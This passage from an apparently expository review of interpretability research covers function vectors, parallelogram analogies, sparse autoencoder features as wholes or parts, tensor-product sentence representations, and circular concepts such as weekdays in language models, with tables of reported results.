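4. Average this effect over many tasks, pick the heads with the largest effects, and add up their average outputs for the relation.

The result is the function vector. The researchers then gave the model a country's name without any examples and added the vector to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the layers. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, ten of the 448 heads were enough. Adding the vector raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding the average of the whole activation instead raised it to only 9.5%. In the largest Llama 2 model, the vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages cover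 only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten examples.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the prompt 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the correct antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

The vector may simply make a group of likely answers more probable. When researchers decode the country-to-capital vector into words, capitals rank highest, with Moscow, Bangkok and Paris at the top. To test this explanation, they built other vectors that favoured the same words by nearly the same amounts. For capitals, accuracy was 83.2% with the original vector and 29.0% with the constructed vector that matched it across the whole vocabulary. For antonyms, the figures were 48.2% and 39.6%. Favouring the right kind of word therefore explains part of the effect, and more of it for some relations than for others.

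Function vector heads and concept heads play different roles in translation. When Feucht, Todd and their co-authors moved the outputs of function vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, Llama-2-7b translated the original German word into English instead of Russian. Moving the outputs of concept heads changed which word was translated but not the output language. The roles aren't fully separate, because in both Llama models the top concept head was also the top function vector head. With another set of languages, moving the outputs of function vector heads did not change the output language.

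### Parallelograms between tasks

Function vectors can form parallelograms of their own, with tasks at the corners instead of words. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might copy the first item, copy the last, give the capital of the first or give the capital of the last. If position and operation combine by addition, then

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

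The researchers extracted the three vectors on the right from GPT-J and added their combination to its activations. They compared this with a vector extracted directly for the fourth task and with ten examples in the prompt:

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
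| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capitals, using the combined vector was nearly twice as accurate as showing the model ten examples, so the parallelogram rule produced something the model could use. The rule failed for translation and had little success with antonyms. Even the success with capitals doesn't establish that the four extracted vectors form a close parallelogram. The vector extracted for the last capital was much less accurate than the combined one, so the two must differ in some way that affects accuracy.

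### Causing a task and staying constant across formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that a relation's function vector depends on how the prompt presents the relation, which suggests that the vector doesn't represent the relation as such. They presented seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and cause to effect, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. For the same relation, function vectors from open questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple choice.

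They therefore also selected heads by a second measure. For each head, they computed the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts, and checked whether pairs with the same relation had higher cosines than other pairs, regardless of format. They added up the outputs of the best heads on this measure to get what they call concept vectors. In all four Llama and Qwen models, none of the top five heads on this measure were among the top five by effect on the answer. In the largest Llama model, even the two top-100 lists shared only six heads.

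Selecting heads because their outputs group by relation, and then showing that the combined outputs group by relation, is partly circular. The steering experiment is better evidence because it uses other prompts. These mixed examples of antonyms with translations into French and ended with a word such as "salty". Left alone, the largest Llama model favoured the French translation, with a probability of 49%, and gave "sweet" only 2%. The researchers then added antonym vectors taken from each format:

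| Source of the antonym vector | Largest increase with function vector | Largest increase with concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | start of a French word for "sweet", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector encoded the prompt format as well as the relation. When extracted from multiple-choice prompts, it made the model more likely to begin its answer with a bracket, as the answers in those prompts do, but did not usefully raise the probability of "sweet". The concept vector made the same word more likely whichever prompt format it came from.

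However, concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. They could strengthen a relation that was already present but not start the task. The title's contrast is a little too sharp, since concept vectors do cause changes when the relation is present. Still, the heads that contribute most to performing a task are mostly different from those that represent the relation most consistently. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that one group might detect the relation and the other carry it out, or that the concept heads might be a backup.

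*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, found that concept vectors could match the correct relation even when the model answered wrongly. It found no stable vector for "previous" or "next". Prompts for these relations grouped by the kind of list or symbol instead, so a relation that is simple to state does not necessarily have one vector for all its uses.

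Finding the same parallelogram offset in many contexts is not evidence that the offset drives the model's answer. Likewise, a vector that reliably produces capitals is not necessarily the parallelogram offset, because it may also contain a good deal of information about the format of the prompt.

### Training function vectors on word pairs

Researchers can also start from a function vector and improve it by training. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, kept all the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the vector, so that adding it made the second word of each training pair more likely. For some relations, ten pairs were enough. They compared the results for GPT-J with no examples in the prompt, averaged over six relations:

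| Vector added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Activation for a word naming the relation, such as "Plural" | 18.0% |
| Difference between two such activations, "Plural" − "Singular" | 18.5% |
| Original function vector | 42.3% |
| Fine-tuned function vector | 75.2% |

The difference between "Plural" and "Singular" is the closest of these to a plain offset, and it barely improved on "Plural" alone. But it comes from the category names, so it doesn't test an offset such as cows − cow.

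Kang and colleagues then used the fine-tuned vectors, which covered 118 relations, to solve analogies whose relation had no vector of its own. Given a pair such as nose and scent, they measured how likely each vector made "scent" after "nose", converted these probabilities into weights, and used a trained linear step to adjust the weights for overlapping relations. They then summed the weighted vectors and added the result while the model completed the second pair, which began with "antenna".

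The gains were largest on difficult analogies between distant subjects, such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to wealth". In GPT-2 and two Llama models, the share of questions with the correct word among the top five answers rose by 14.5 to 20.5 percentage points, with GPT-2 gaining the most. On analogy questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, the gains ranged from 4.4 points for Llama 2 to 18.6 for GPT-J. Scores on easier analogies between close subjects hardly changed, perhaps because the models could already solve them by association.

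In one of two experiments, fine-tuning also brought GPT-J's internal similarities between relations closer to human judgements. The correlation was 0.61 without a vector, 0.67 with the original vectors and 0.83 with the fine-tuned ones. In the other experiment, fine-tuning added almost nothing to the original vectors' correlation of 0.78.

Fine-tuned vectors work better than the originals but are weaker evidence of how the model works on its own. The original vector is a sum of outputs that the model's heads produce while reading examples. Training can move it to a point that the model's own activations never reach, as long as later layers respond with the right word. Starting from random values generally worked less well, which suggests that the heads' outputs contain useful information about the relation. To test whether the model uses the fine-tuned direction, researchers would have to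 remove it from the activations during ordinary prompts and check whether the answers get worse.

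## Sentences built from known parts, and whether SAE features are wholes or parts

Here, a whole is a feature for a complete item, such as queen, and a part is a feature for a property that several items share, such as royal. The earlier toy dictionaries showed that a parallelogram can appear among decoder vectors only if each corner has its own feature. If the features are shared properties instead, the parallelogram appears in the codes.

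### How many vectors four words need

Take the same toy words, with their coordinates for person, female and royal. Suppose that the four words are equally common and that the SAE's bias is zero. At least three dictionaries then reconstruct the words exactly:

| Features | Decoder vectors | Average active features | Parallelogram among decoder vectors | Parallelogram among codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
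| man, woman, king, queen | 4 | 1 | Nearly (cosine 0.96) | No |
| man, woman, royal | 3 | 1.5 | No | Exact |
| person, female, royal | 3 | 2 | No | Exact |

As before, the wholes have the lowest sparsity penalty when there is room for four features. With room for three, the clean parts still don't have the lowest penalty. A dictionary of man, woman and royal needs fewer active features, with king as man + royal and queen as woman + royal, because "person" is folded into the vector for woman. Researchers call this absorption, where a specific feature takes over the contribution of a general one, which then stops being active on some of the inputs it should cover.

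A higher penalty leads to less accurate reconstructions. If each active feature adds λ to the loss, the best exact dictionary with three features has an average loss of 1.5λ per word. An SAE could instead give king and queen a feature each and use a third, pointing between man and woman, for both man and woman. This dictionary uses one active feature per word and has an average squared error of about 0.10, so its loss is lower once λ exceeds about 0.19. Neither the decoder vectors nor the codes then contain the parallelogram, although the activations still form an exact one.

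*HiPACE* (2026) derives a threshold of this kind for a family of related concepts. Let v be a direction that the whole family shares, and let each member be v + αrᵢ, where the rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to one another and all have length 1. If k members are present at once, a dictionary of members costs λk and makes no error. A dictionary with only the shared direction costs λ and makes an error of α²k. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

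λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For two members the threshold is 2α², and for many it approaches α². When only one member is present, the shared direction never wins.

Dictionary size matters because the number of wholes grows faster than the number of parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes, which make six parts (3 + 3) or nine wholes (3 × 3). An SAE with a feature for each part represents a blue square with two active features, while an SAE with a feature for each whole needs only one. Parallelograms such as blue square, blue circle, red square and red circle appear only among the wholes, which contain nine of them.

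On this account, small dictionaries contain mostly parts, and parallelograms among decoder vectors become more common as dictionaries grow. This would make the mostly noisy result among Gemma's decoder vectors less surprising, since the smallest dictionaries in the main Gemma Scope release have about 16,000 features.

### Sentences as fillers in roles

With ordinary text, nobody knows in advance which parts a model represents. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) avoids this problem by generating sentences from a template, "the (subject) will (verb) the (object)". The subjects and objects are 77 occupations, such as actor and chef, and there are five verbs (see, help, visit, teach and call), which gives 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 sentences. A dictionary of wholes would need a feature for each sentence, with one active at a time, while a dictionary of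 parts would need 159 features, with three active at a time.

Adding up word vectors isn't enough to represent these sentences, because "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would have the same sum. A tensor product representation avoids the problem by binding each word, the filler, to its position, the role. Fillers and roles each have a vector, and binding takes their outer product, which is a table of every number in one vector times every number in the other. For a filler (2,1) and a role (1,3), the table has the rows (2,6) and (1,3). The representation of the sentence is the sum

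f_actor ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_chef ⊗ r_object

where ⊗ stands for the outer product. Swapping actor and chef changes this sum. To read out the subject, multiply the table by a vector whose dot product is 1 with r_subject and 0 with the other roles, which leaves f_actor.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and to three language models. For the language models, they used the last layer's activation at the full stop. The fitted version flattens the table into one long vector, multiplies it by a learned matrix W and adds a constant b. On sentences left out of the fitting, it explained 90% to 94% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors and 64% to 74% of the variation in the language models' activations.

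Additive analogies follow directly. Consider

- a = "the actor will help the student"
- b = "the lawyer will help the student"
- c = "the actor will see the chef"
- d = "the lawyer will see the chef"

In b − a, the constant and the terms for "help" and "student" cancel. In d − c, the constant and the terms for "see" and "chef" cancel. Writing vec for the flattening step, both differences are

W vec((f_lawyer − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject)

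so the four sentences form an exact parallelogram if the formula holds exactly.

Zhang and McCoy tested 44,468 such analogies, with all 29,645 sentences as candidates, including the three given in the analogy. Offsets computed from the fitted formula were at least as accurate as offsets taken from the models. In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, offsets for the same substitution had an average cosine of 0.89 with each other, and the computed offsets had a cosine of 0.94 with those taken from the model. In a similar test on small recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse six-token sequences, the correct sequence ranked first for 99.2% of analogies.

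A cosine of 0.89 is far above the averages of 0.3 or less for word2vec, but the sentence analogy is easier because both sides replace "actor" with "lawyer". An analogy such as Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern has four different words. The result shows that a subject contributes nearly the same vector whatever the verb and object are. It doesn't show that different pairs of words share an offset.

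### Do the same fillers serve different roles?

The good fit and the analogies don't establish that the models bind fillers to roles. The embedding-model versions of the formula use 128 numbers for each filler and four for each role. With only 82 fillers and three roles, that is enough for W to give each of the 159 combinations of filler and role any vector. A list of 159 unrelated vectors, one for actor as subject, another for actor as object and so on, could therefore fit the sentences equally well and would predict the same analogies.

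Only the tensor formula makes predictions about combinations absent from the data used to fit it. In an appendix, Zhang and McCoy refitted the embedding models without any sentence that had one of seven chosen nouns as its subject or one of seven others as its object. On average, the formula still explained 95.1% of the variation in sentences with these combinations, compared with 97.3% in new sentences without them. Nearly all the test sentences had just one unseen combination, so the fitting data covered the rest of the sentence. But a subject or object accounts for much of the variation in such short sentences, so complete failure on it would have lowered the score substantially. This is good evidence that actor as subject and actor as object have something systematic in common.

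A search for equal offsets could miss that regularity. Before the multiplication by W, the dot product of two bound pairs is

(f ⊗ r) · (g ⊗ s) = (f · g)(r · s)

The cosine between the actor-to-lawyer offset for subjects and the same offset for objects therefore equals the cosine between the two role vectors. If the roles are perpendicular, the offsets are too, even though both come from the same pair of fillers. To find this pattern among an SAE's decoder vectors, one would have to fit a linear map from the subject features to the object features and test it on new words.

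Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the language models use this structure. They gave each model a prompt such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which it should continue with "actor". In standard activation patching, researchers copy in an activation from the same prompt with "linguist" as the subject and check whether the answer shifts to "linguist". Zhang and McCoy compared this with patches that used the difference predicted by the formula instead of a second run of the model. Across all layers and tokens, the effects of the two kinds of patch had correlations of at least 0.9998 in the three models and differed by 0.0014 or less on average. Patches at many positions have little effect by either method, which lowers the average difference. Still, the results are direct evidence that changing the filler bound to the subject changes the answer.

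### Standard, supervised and constructed SAEs

On the same sentences, Zhang and McCoy compared three kinds of SAE:

1. Standard SAEs keep the strongest features for each sentence, and the training loss doesn't tell them what the parts are.
2. Supervised SAEs have one feature for each of the 159 parts, and an extra term in the loss rewards a feature for being active when its part is present.
3. Constructed SAEs also have 159 features, but skip SAE training. The fitted formula supplies the encoder, by reading out the filler in a role and comparing it with a given word. The decoder is a generalised inverse of the encoder.

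They measured the variation each SAE explained and what they call feature quality. This is the probability that a feature is more active on a random sentence containing its part than on a random sentence without it, so guessing scores 50%. For standard SAEs, they matched each feature with the part that suited it best on the training sentences. Each SAE cell gives the variation explained and then the feature quality, in percent:

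| Model | Fit of the formula | Standard SAE | Supervised SAE | Constructed SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 94.0 | 98.0 / 72.5 | 96.8 / 100.0 | 92.9 / 99.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 91.6 | 98.9 / 92.6 | 98.7 / 97.3 | 96.8 / 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 90.0 | 97.9 / 80.8 | 96.5 / 99.4 | 91.6 / 99.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.5 | 97.1 / 94.1 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 99.3 / 94.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 64.4 | 98.4 / 94.0 | 98.9 / 99.9 | 98.2 / 99.3 |
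| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.2 | 99.0 / 97.9 | 99.1 / 99.5 | 98.5 / 99.9 |

The high quality of the constructed features shows that linear readouts can find the known parts in all six models. It doesn't show that ordinary training finds them, and the standard SAEs did worse on this measure in every model.

The constructed SAEs explain up to 99% of the variation in language models' activations, while the formula behind them explains at most 74%. The gap arises because the formula uses only which words are present, while the SAEs compute the strengths of their features from the actual activation, so the strengths can vary continuously and pick up other information. The construction also doesn't limit how many of the 159 features are active. The SAEs' reconstruction scores are therefore weak evidence that three parts make up each sentence.

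Feature quality also favours parts by design. Suppose a standard SAE learns a feature that is active exactly when a sentence begins "the doctor will see". Its best match among the parts is "doctor" as subject. The feature is active on only a fifth of the sentences with that subject, and the other four fifths tie with sentences that have other subjects, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. A feature that perfectly picks out a combination can therefore score almost as badly as a random one. The standard SAEs had 1,024 to 4,096 features, with 8 to 128 active per sentence, which left room for many such combinations. Zhang and McCoy don't report how many the SAEs learned.

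The higher scores of standard SAEs on the language models may also come from how the experimenters chose the settings. For those models they picked the SAE with the best feature quality on validation sentences, while for embedding models they picked the one with the best balance of sparsity and reconstruction.

### Splitting the Einstein feature

For SAEs trained on ordinary text, there is no list of true parts to compare the features with. Leask and colleagues looked for parts by training a second, smaller SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. If the decoder vector for "blue square" is roughly blue + square, the meta-SAE should find those two directions, because other decoder vectors contain them too.

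The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and decomposed the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. It used about four of its own features for each decoder vector. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split a feature for rugby into parts that included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Because these parts mix meaning and spelling, a single SAE feature can include the kind of distractor that analogy researchers try to remove.

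To test whether these splits were meaningful, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The parts also closely resembled features of an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE. When the researchers replaced each part with its nearest match from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

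The parts explained 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors, leaving a lot that is specific to each feature. A rough calculation shows how much this would weaken a parallelogram. Suppose four equal, perpendicular parts make up 55% of a decoder vector's squared length, and the other 45% is unrelated to anything else. Now take two pairs of features that differ by the same swap of one part for another. The swap contributes 0.275 to the squared length of each pair's offset and the unrelated remainder contributes 0.9, so the cosine between the offsets is 0.275/1.175, or about 0.23. This is in the range of the word2vec averages and well above chance in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But it is lower than the cosine of 0.5 between any two differences that start from the same feature when the features are perpendicular, so a K-means search could easily miss the parallelogram.

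Some corners of a parallelogram may be missing. Leask and colleagues also added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If an added feature had a cosine below 0.7 with every feature already there, it usually improved the reconstruction, so it carried information the smaller SAE lacked. Between SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 of the larger one's features were new in this sense, including one for the phrase "make sure". Most of the others repeated information the smaller SAE already had. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, as one would expect of wholes made from smaller parts.

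One response is to train the main SAE and the meta-SAE together, penalising decoder vectors that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild from a few shared directions (*MetaSAEs*, 2026). If the penalty worked perfectly, it would also remove parallelograms among decoder vectors, since "blue square" and "red square" would no longer have features of their own.

### When the parts come back

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of indivisible features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) disagree in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that a representation has a unique set of basic parts, which they call atoms, and that sufficiently large SAEs recover them if enough features can be active at once.

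They illustrate this with a family of three atoms for pet, dog and cat, where every input with a dog or a cat is also about a pet. If an SAE has only one feature for this family, the best choice is mostly pet with a little dog and cat mixed in, and it is active for all three. With two features, the best choice is pet + dog and pet + cat, so no feature covers pets in general. With three, the SAE can learn separate features for pet, dog and cat. The general feature therefore disappears in medium-sized SAEs and returns in large ones.

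This result differs from the four-word example, where extra room favoured wholes, because Peng and colleagues let the strengths of the atoms vary separately. Suppose an input contains pet with strength p and dog with strength q, each distributed uniformly and independently between 0 and 1. A single vector halfway between the two directions can only capture their average strength, which leaves a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. Two separate features leave no error but add one more λ to the loss. The parts therefore give a lower loss when λ is below 1/12, and the whole does when λ is above it. In the four-word example, royalty has the same strength in every queen, so a single feature for the whole leaves no error.

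The uniqueness theorem applies when the strengths vary richly enough in this way. Any exact dictionary with fewer features than there are atoms must then sometimes use at least twice as many active features. A second theorem covers SAEs that are too small to hold all the atoms. An SAE with m features recovers every atom whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of the atoms outside the m most common. This guarantee is weak. For example, if frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

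To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the outputs of two large embedding models. About 70% of the decoder vectors in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match (a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their decoder vectors, compared with a median of 1% for principal components.

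The pet pattern appeared in features for the first letters of a text. The figures show how often a feature was active on each two-letter beginning:

| SAE size | Feature | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | a | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | a | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | ab | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | a | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | ab | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

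In the SAE with 2,048 features, the decoder vector for "ab" was about 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" vector plus 0.36 times its "a" vector. This blend is a whole in the sense used here. Such a blend would still have a cosine of roughly 0.85 with the pure "ab" vector and count as a match, which is a weakness of the matching test. The 70% therefore includes features that are only mostly the same.

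The SAEs differed in sparsity as well as size, from 32 active features per text in the smallest to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues raised the number in the smaller SAEs to match, the general feature no longer disappeared, so they suggest that too strict a sparsity limit is the main cause of splitting. This could reconcile their results with those of Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs grew from 768 to 98,304 features while the average number active stayed between 35 and 44. By this reasoning, those SAEs learned wholes because they had plenty of features but could use few at a time. The same may be true of the Gemma SAE with 41 active features. But the evidence for the atomic theory comes from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues leave residual streams to future work.

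### Why atoms cannot form parallelograms

If the atomic theory is right, a search for parallelograms among the decoder vectors of an ideal SAE should find nothing. Suppose the vectors for man, woman, king and queen form an exact parallelogram, so that queen − king = woman − man. Rearranging gives

queen + man = woman + king

An input that activates queen and man would then have the same activation as one that activates woman and king, and no encoder could tell which pair was present. The theory excludes this by assumption. It requires that for any list v of feature strengths, positive or negative, with at most 2k non-zero entries,

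‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where B is the matrix of decoder vectors, k is the maximum number of active features and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Setting v to 1 for b and c and to −1 for a and d gives

‖(b − a) − (d − c)‖ ≥ 2γ

whenever k is at least 2. The left-hand side is the Euclidean gap between the offsets, so it can't be zero. The theory doesn't say how large γ is, and a small value would still allow approximate parallelograms.

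Features became more nearly perpendicular in the largest SAEs. Among the decoder vectors selected for beginnings with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 with 32,768 features to 0.008 with 131,072. Four perpendicular vectors of length 1 have offsets with a cosine of 0 and a gap of 2, so they are far from forming a parallelogram.

Even when an SAE finds the right parts, their directions may not be fixed. If dog is active only when pet is, then for any t ≥ 0

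p · pet + q · dog = (p + tq) · pet + q · (dog − t · pet)

An SAE can therefore subtract any amount of the pet vector from the dog vector and compensate by activating the pet feature more strongly. The features are active on the same inputs with or without this change, and the SAE is equally sparse and accurate. The theorem about hierarchies therefore guarantees only that the SAE finds when each feature is active, not the direction of its vector. Two SAEs could have dog and pet features that are active on exactly the same inputs, but different offsets between the two vectors.

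If larger dictionaries mainly combine parts into wholes, parallelograms among the decoder vectors of Gemma's SAEs should become more common with dictionary size. If the atomic theory holds for residual streams, parallelograms should become rarer again once the dictionary is large and enough features can be active. Repeating the search over several sizes, while varying the number of active features separately, would help decide between these predictions. The codes are worth searching too. Curved concepts, which can spread over many features, need a different search.

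### Studying neurons instead

Some researchers argue that models need no learned dictionary because their neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, are already readable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job if one counts positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Neurons also don't directly replace SAEs of the residual stream, where Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect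 superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects superposition.

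## Curved concepts spread over many SAE features

The relation "next day" can't be a fixed offset, because the days form a cycle. A circle can represent it instead. If the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then

- Tuesday = (0.623, 0.782)
- Thursday = (−0.901, 0.434)
- Friday = (−0.901, −0.434)

and two of the offsets are

Tuesday − Monday = (−0.377, 0.782)

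Friday − Thursday = (0, −0.868)

If the seven days are spaced evenly counterclockwise around a unit circle, with Monday at (1, 0), the offsets from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday are both 0.868 long. But they point 154 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.90. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday offset to Thursday gives (−1.278, 1.216). The nearest day to this point, excluding Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, is Wednesday, so the parallelogram rule gives Wednesday instead of Friday.

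The relation is still simple, since moving to the next day rotates every point by about 51 degrees. In a linear map Wh + b, W would be this rotation and b would be zero, whereas a parallelogram requires W to be the identity.

Circles can also produce false positives. Sunday, Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday form a trapezoid in which the line from Sunday to Wednesday is exactly parallel to the line from Monday to Tuesday, although the first pair is three days apart and the second only one.

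### The first circles among SAE features

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find such circles. They grouped features whose decoder vectors had high cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, they found separate groups in which the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

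"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" counts several dimensions as a single feature only if no choice of axes splits them into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. By this test, the parallelogram of man, woman, king and queen is two features, because gender and royalty can vary independently. The circle of days of the week is one feature, because a day's position along one axis restricts its position along the other.

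### Why language produces circles

The theory of parallelograms in word embeddings starts from attributes with two values. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, instead considers position in time, and assumes that how strongly two months co-occur in text depends only on the time between them.

Four seasons are enough to show how this leads to a circle. Suppose the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors

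winter = (1, 0), spring = (0, 1), summer = (−1, 0), autumn = (0, −1)

have exactly these dot products, and they lie on a circle in calendar order. They also form a square, in which spring − winter equals summer − autumn. That parallelogram is useless as an analogy, because it goes forward in time in one pair and backward in the other. The attribute model gives man, woman, queen and king the same pattern of dot products if gender and royalty are equally strong. Four words therefore can't show whether a concept is a circle or a pair of attributes, but seven days or twelve months can.

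For a longer cycle, with t as the angle around the year, the vector of each word is

(a₁ cos t, a₁ sin t, a₂ cos 2t, a₂ sin 2t, …)

For the months of the year, the amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on shrink as the frequency rises. The two strongest components therefore trace a circle, and the weaker ones add ripples. Sequences that don't repeat, such as historical years, give an open curve instead.

Karkada and colleagues also erased the co-occurrences between months from a table built from Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order, much as king and queen kept their positions when Chiang and colleagues deleted the sentences containing both words. The information comes from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often with December than with August. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding number words was not.

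### Curves in Llama

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, looks for curved concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. "Manifold" is the field's name for such a curve or surface. They gave the model texts that differed mainly in one quantity and took the last token's activation at layer 19, which has 4,096 numbers. Principal component analysis then showed these shapes:

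| Concept | Shape | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Days, at various times | circle | 420 |
| Years | helix | 199 |
| Colours, given as codes | paraboloid (a bowl) | about 900 |
| Temperature | line, often bent | 150 |
| Age | line, often bent | 99 |
| Geographical coordinates | branching tree | about 4,000 |

To test whether the shapes affect the output, they divided each concept's range into five to ten bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved one prompt's activation in small steps from one average to the next. For temperature, the prompt ended in "which is", and the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly and in the expected order.

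This shows that the positions of the averages matter to the model, but it is weaker evidence that the points between them mean anything. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, had reported that distances along such curves match distances between the model's output distributions. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that for weekdays in the same Llama model this depends on the layer. Moving an activation around the circle at layer 28, near the output, changed the model's behaviour fairly smoothly. At layer 2, the behaviour barely changed near each day and then changed quickly between days.

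Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a time of day moved an activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The weekday circle therefore looks like seven separate states in a ring. They did not test temperature or colour, which vary continuously and may behave differently.

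Their data also contain an approximate parallelogram, formed by two days in two contexts rather than by four days. In ordinary web text, the preceding words moved all seven days by roughly the same vector. Tuesday − Monday is therefore about the same across contexts, so day and context combine by addition even though the days lie on a circle.

The model also doesn't have to calculate by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February. Engels and colleagues had changed answers by moving the activation for a day or month to another point on its circle. The two findings are compatible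 if the model uses the circle to identify the month in the question, then uses ordinary addition to calculate the answer.

### Few features or many

An SAE can represent a circle with a small set of features that serve as shared coordinates, or with many features that each cover one stretch. Seven days on a circle centred on the SAE's bias show the difference. Both of these dictionaries reconstruct the days exactly:

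| Dictionary | Average active features | Decoder vectors | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, 120 degrees apart | 1.86 | a triangle, with only one corner at a day | a closed loop through the days in order |
| One feature per day | 1 | the seven days in a circle | seven points, all equally far apart |

In the first dictionary, only one decoder vector corresponds to a day, Monday. In the second, each vector has a clear meaning, but the codes don't show that Tuesday is closer to Monday than Friday is. The penalty on active features favours the second dictionary for the same reason it favours wholes over parts.

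Bhalla and colleagues call the first arrangement compact capture. It requires one fixed group of features to reconstruct the whole shape, with no more features than the number of dimensions the shape spans. A circle lies in a plane, so its limit is two features. This limit is slightly too strict for a standard SAE, because two vectors with non-negative strengths can reach only the wedge between them. They call the second arrangement shattering. Dilution falls between the two, with several overlapping features active at each point and the set of active features changing along the curve.

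On a continuous circle, adding features keeps reducing the error. If one feature is active at a time, seven evenly spaced features leave an error of 6.5% of the squared length, 14 leave 1.7% and 28 leave 0.4%. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw a similarly gradual improvement when they trained SAEs on points from a circle, with the loss levelling off only after the SAEs had dozens of features.

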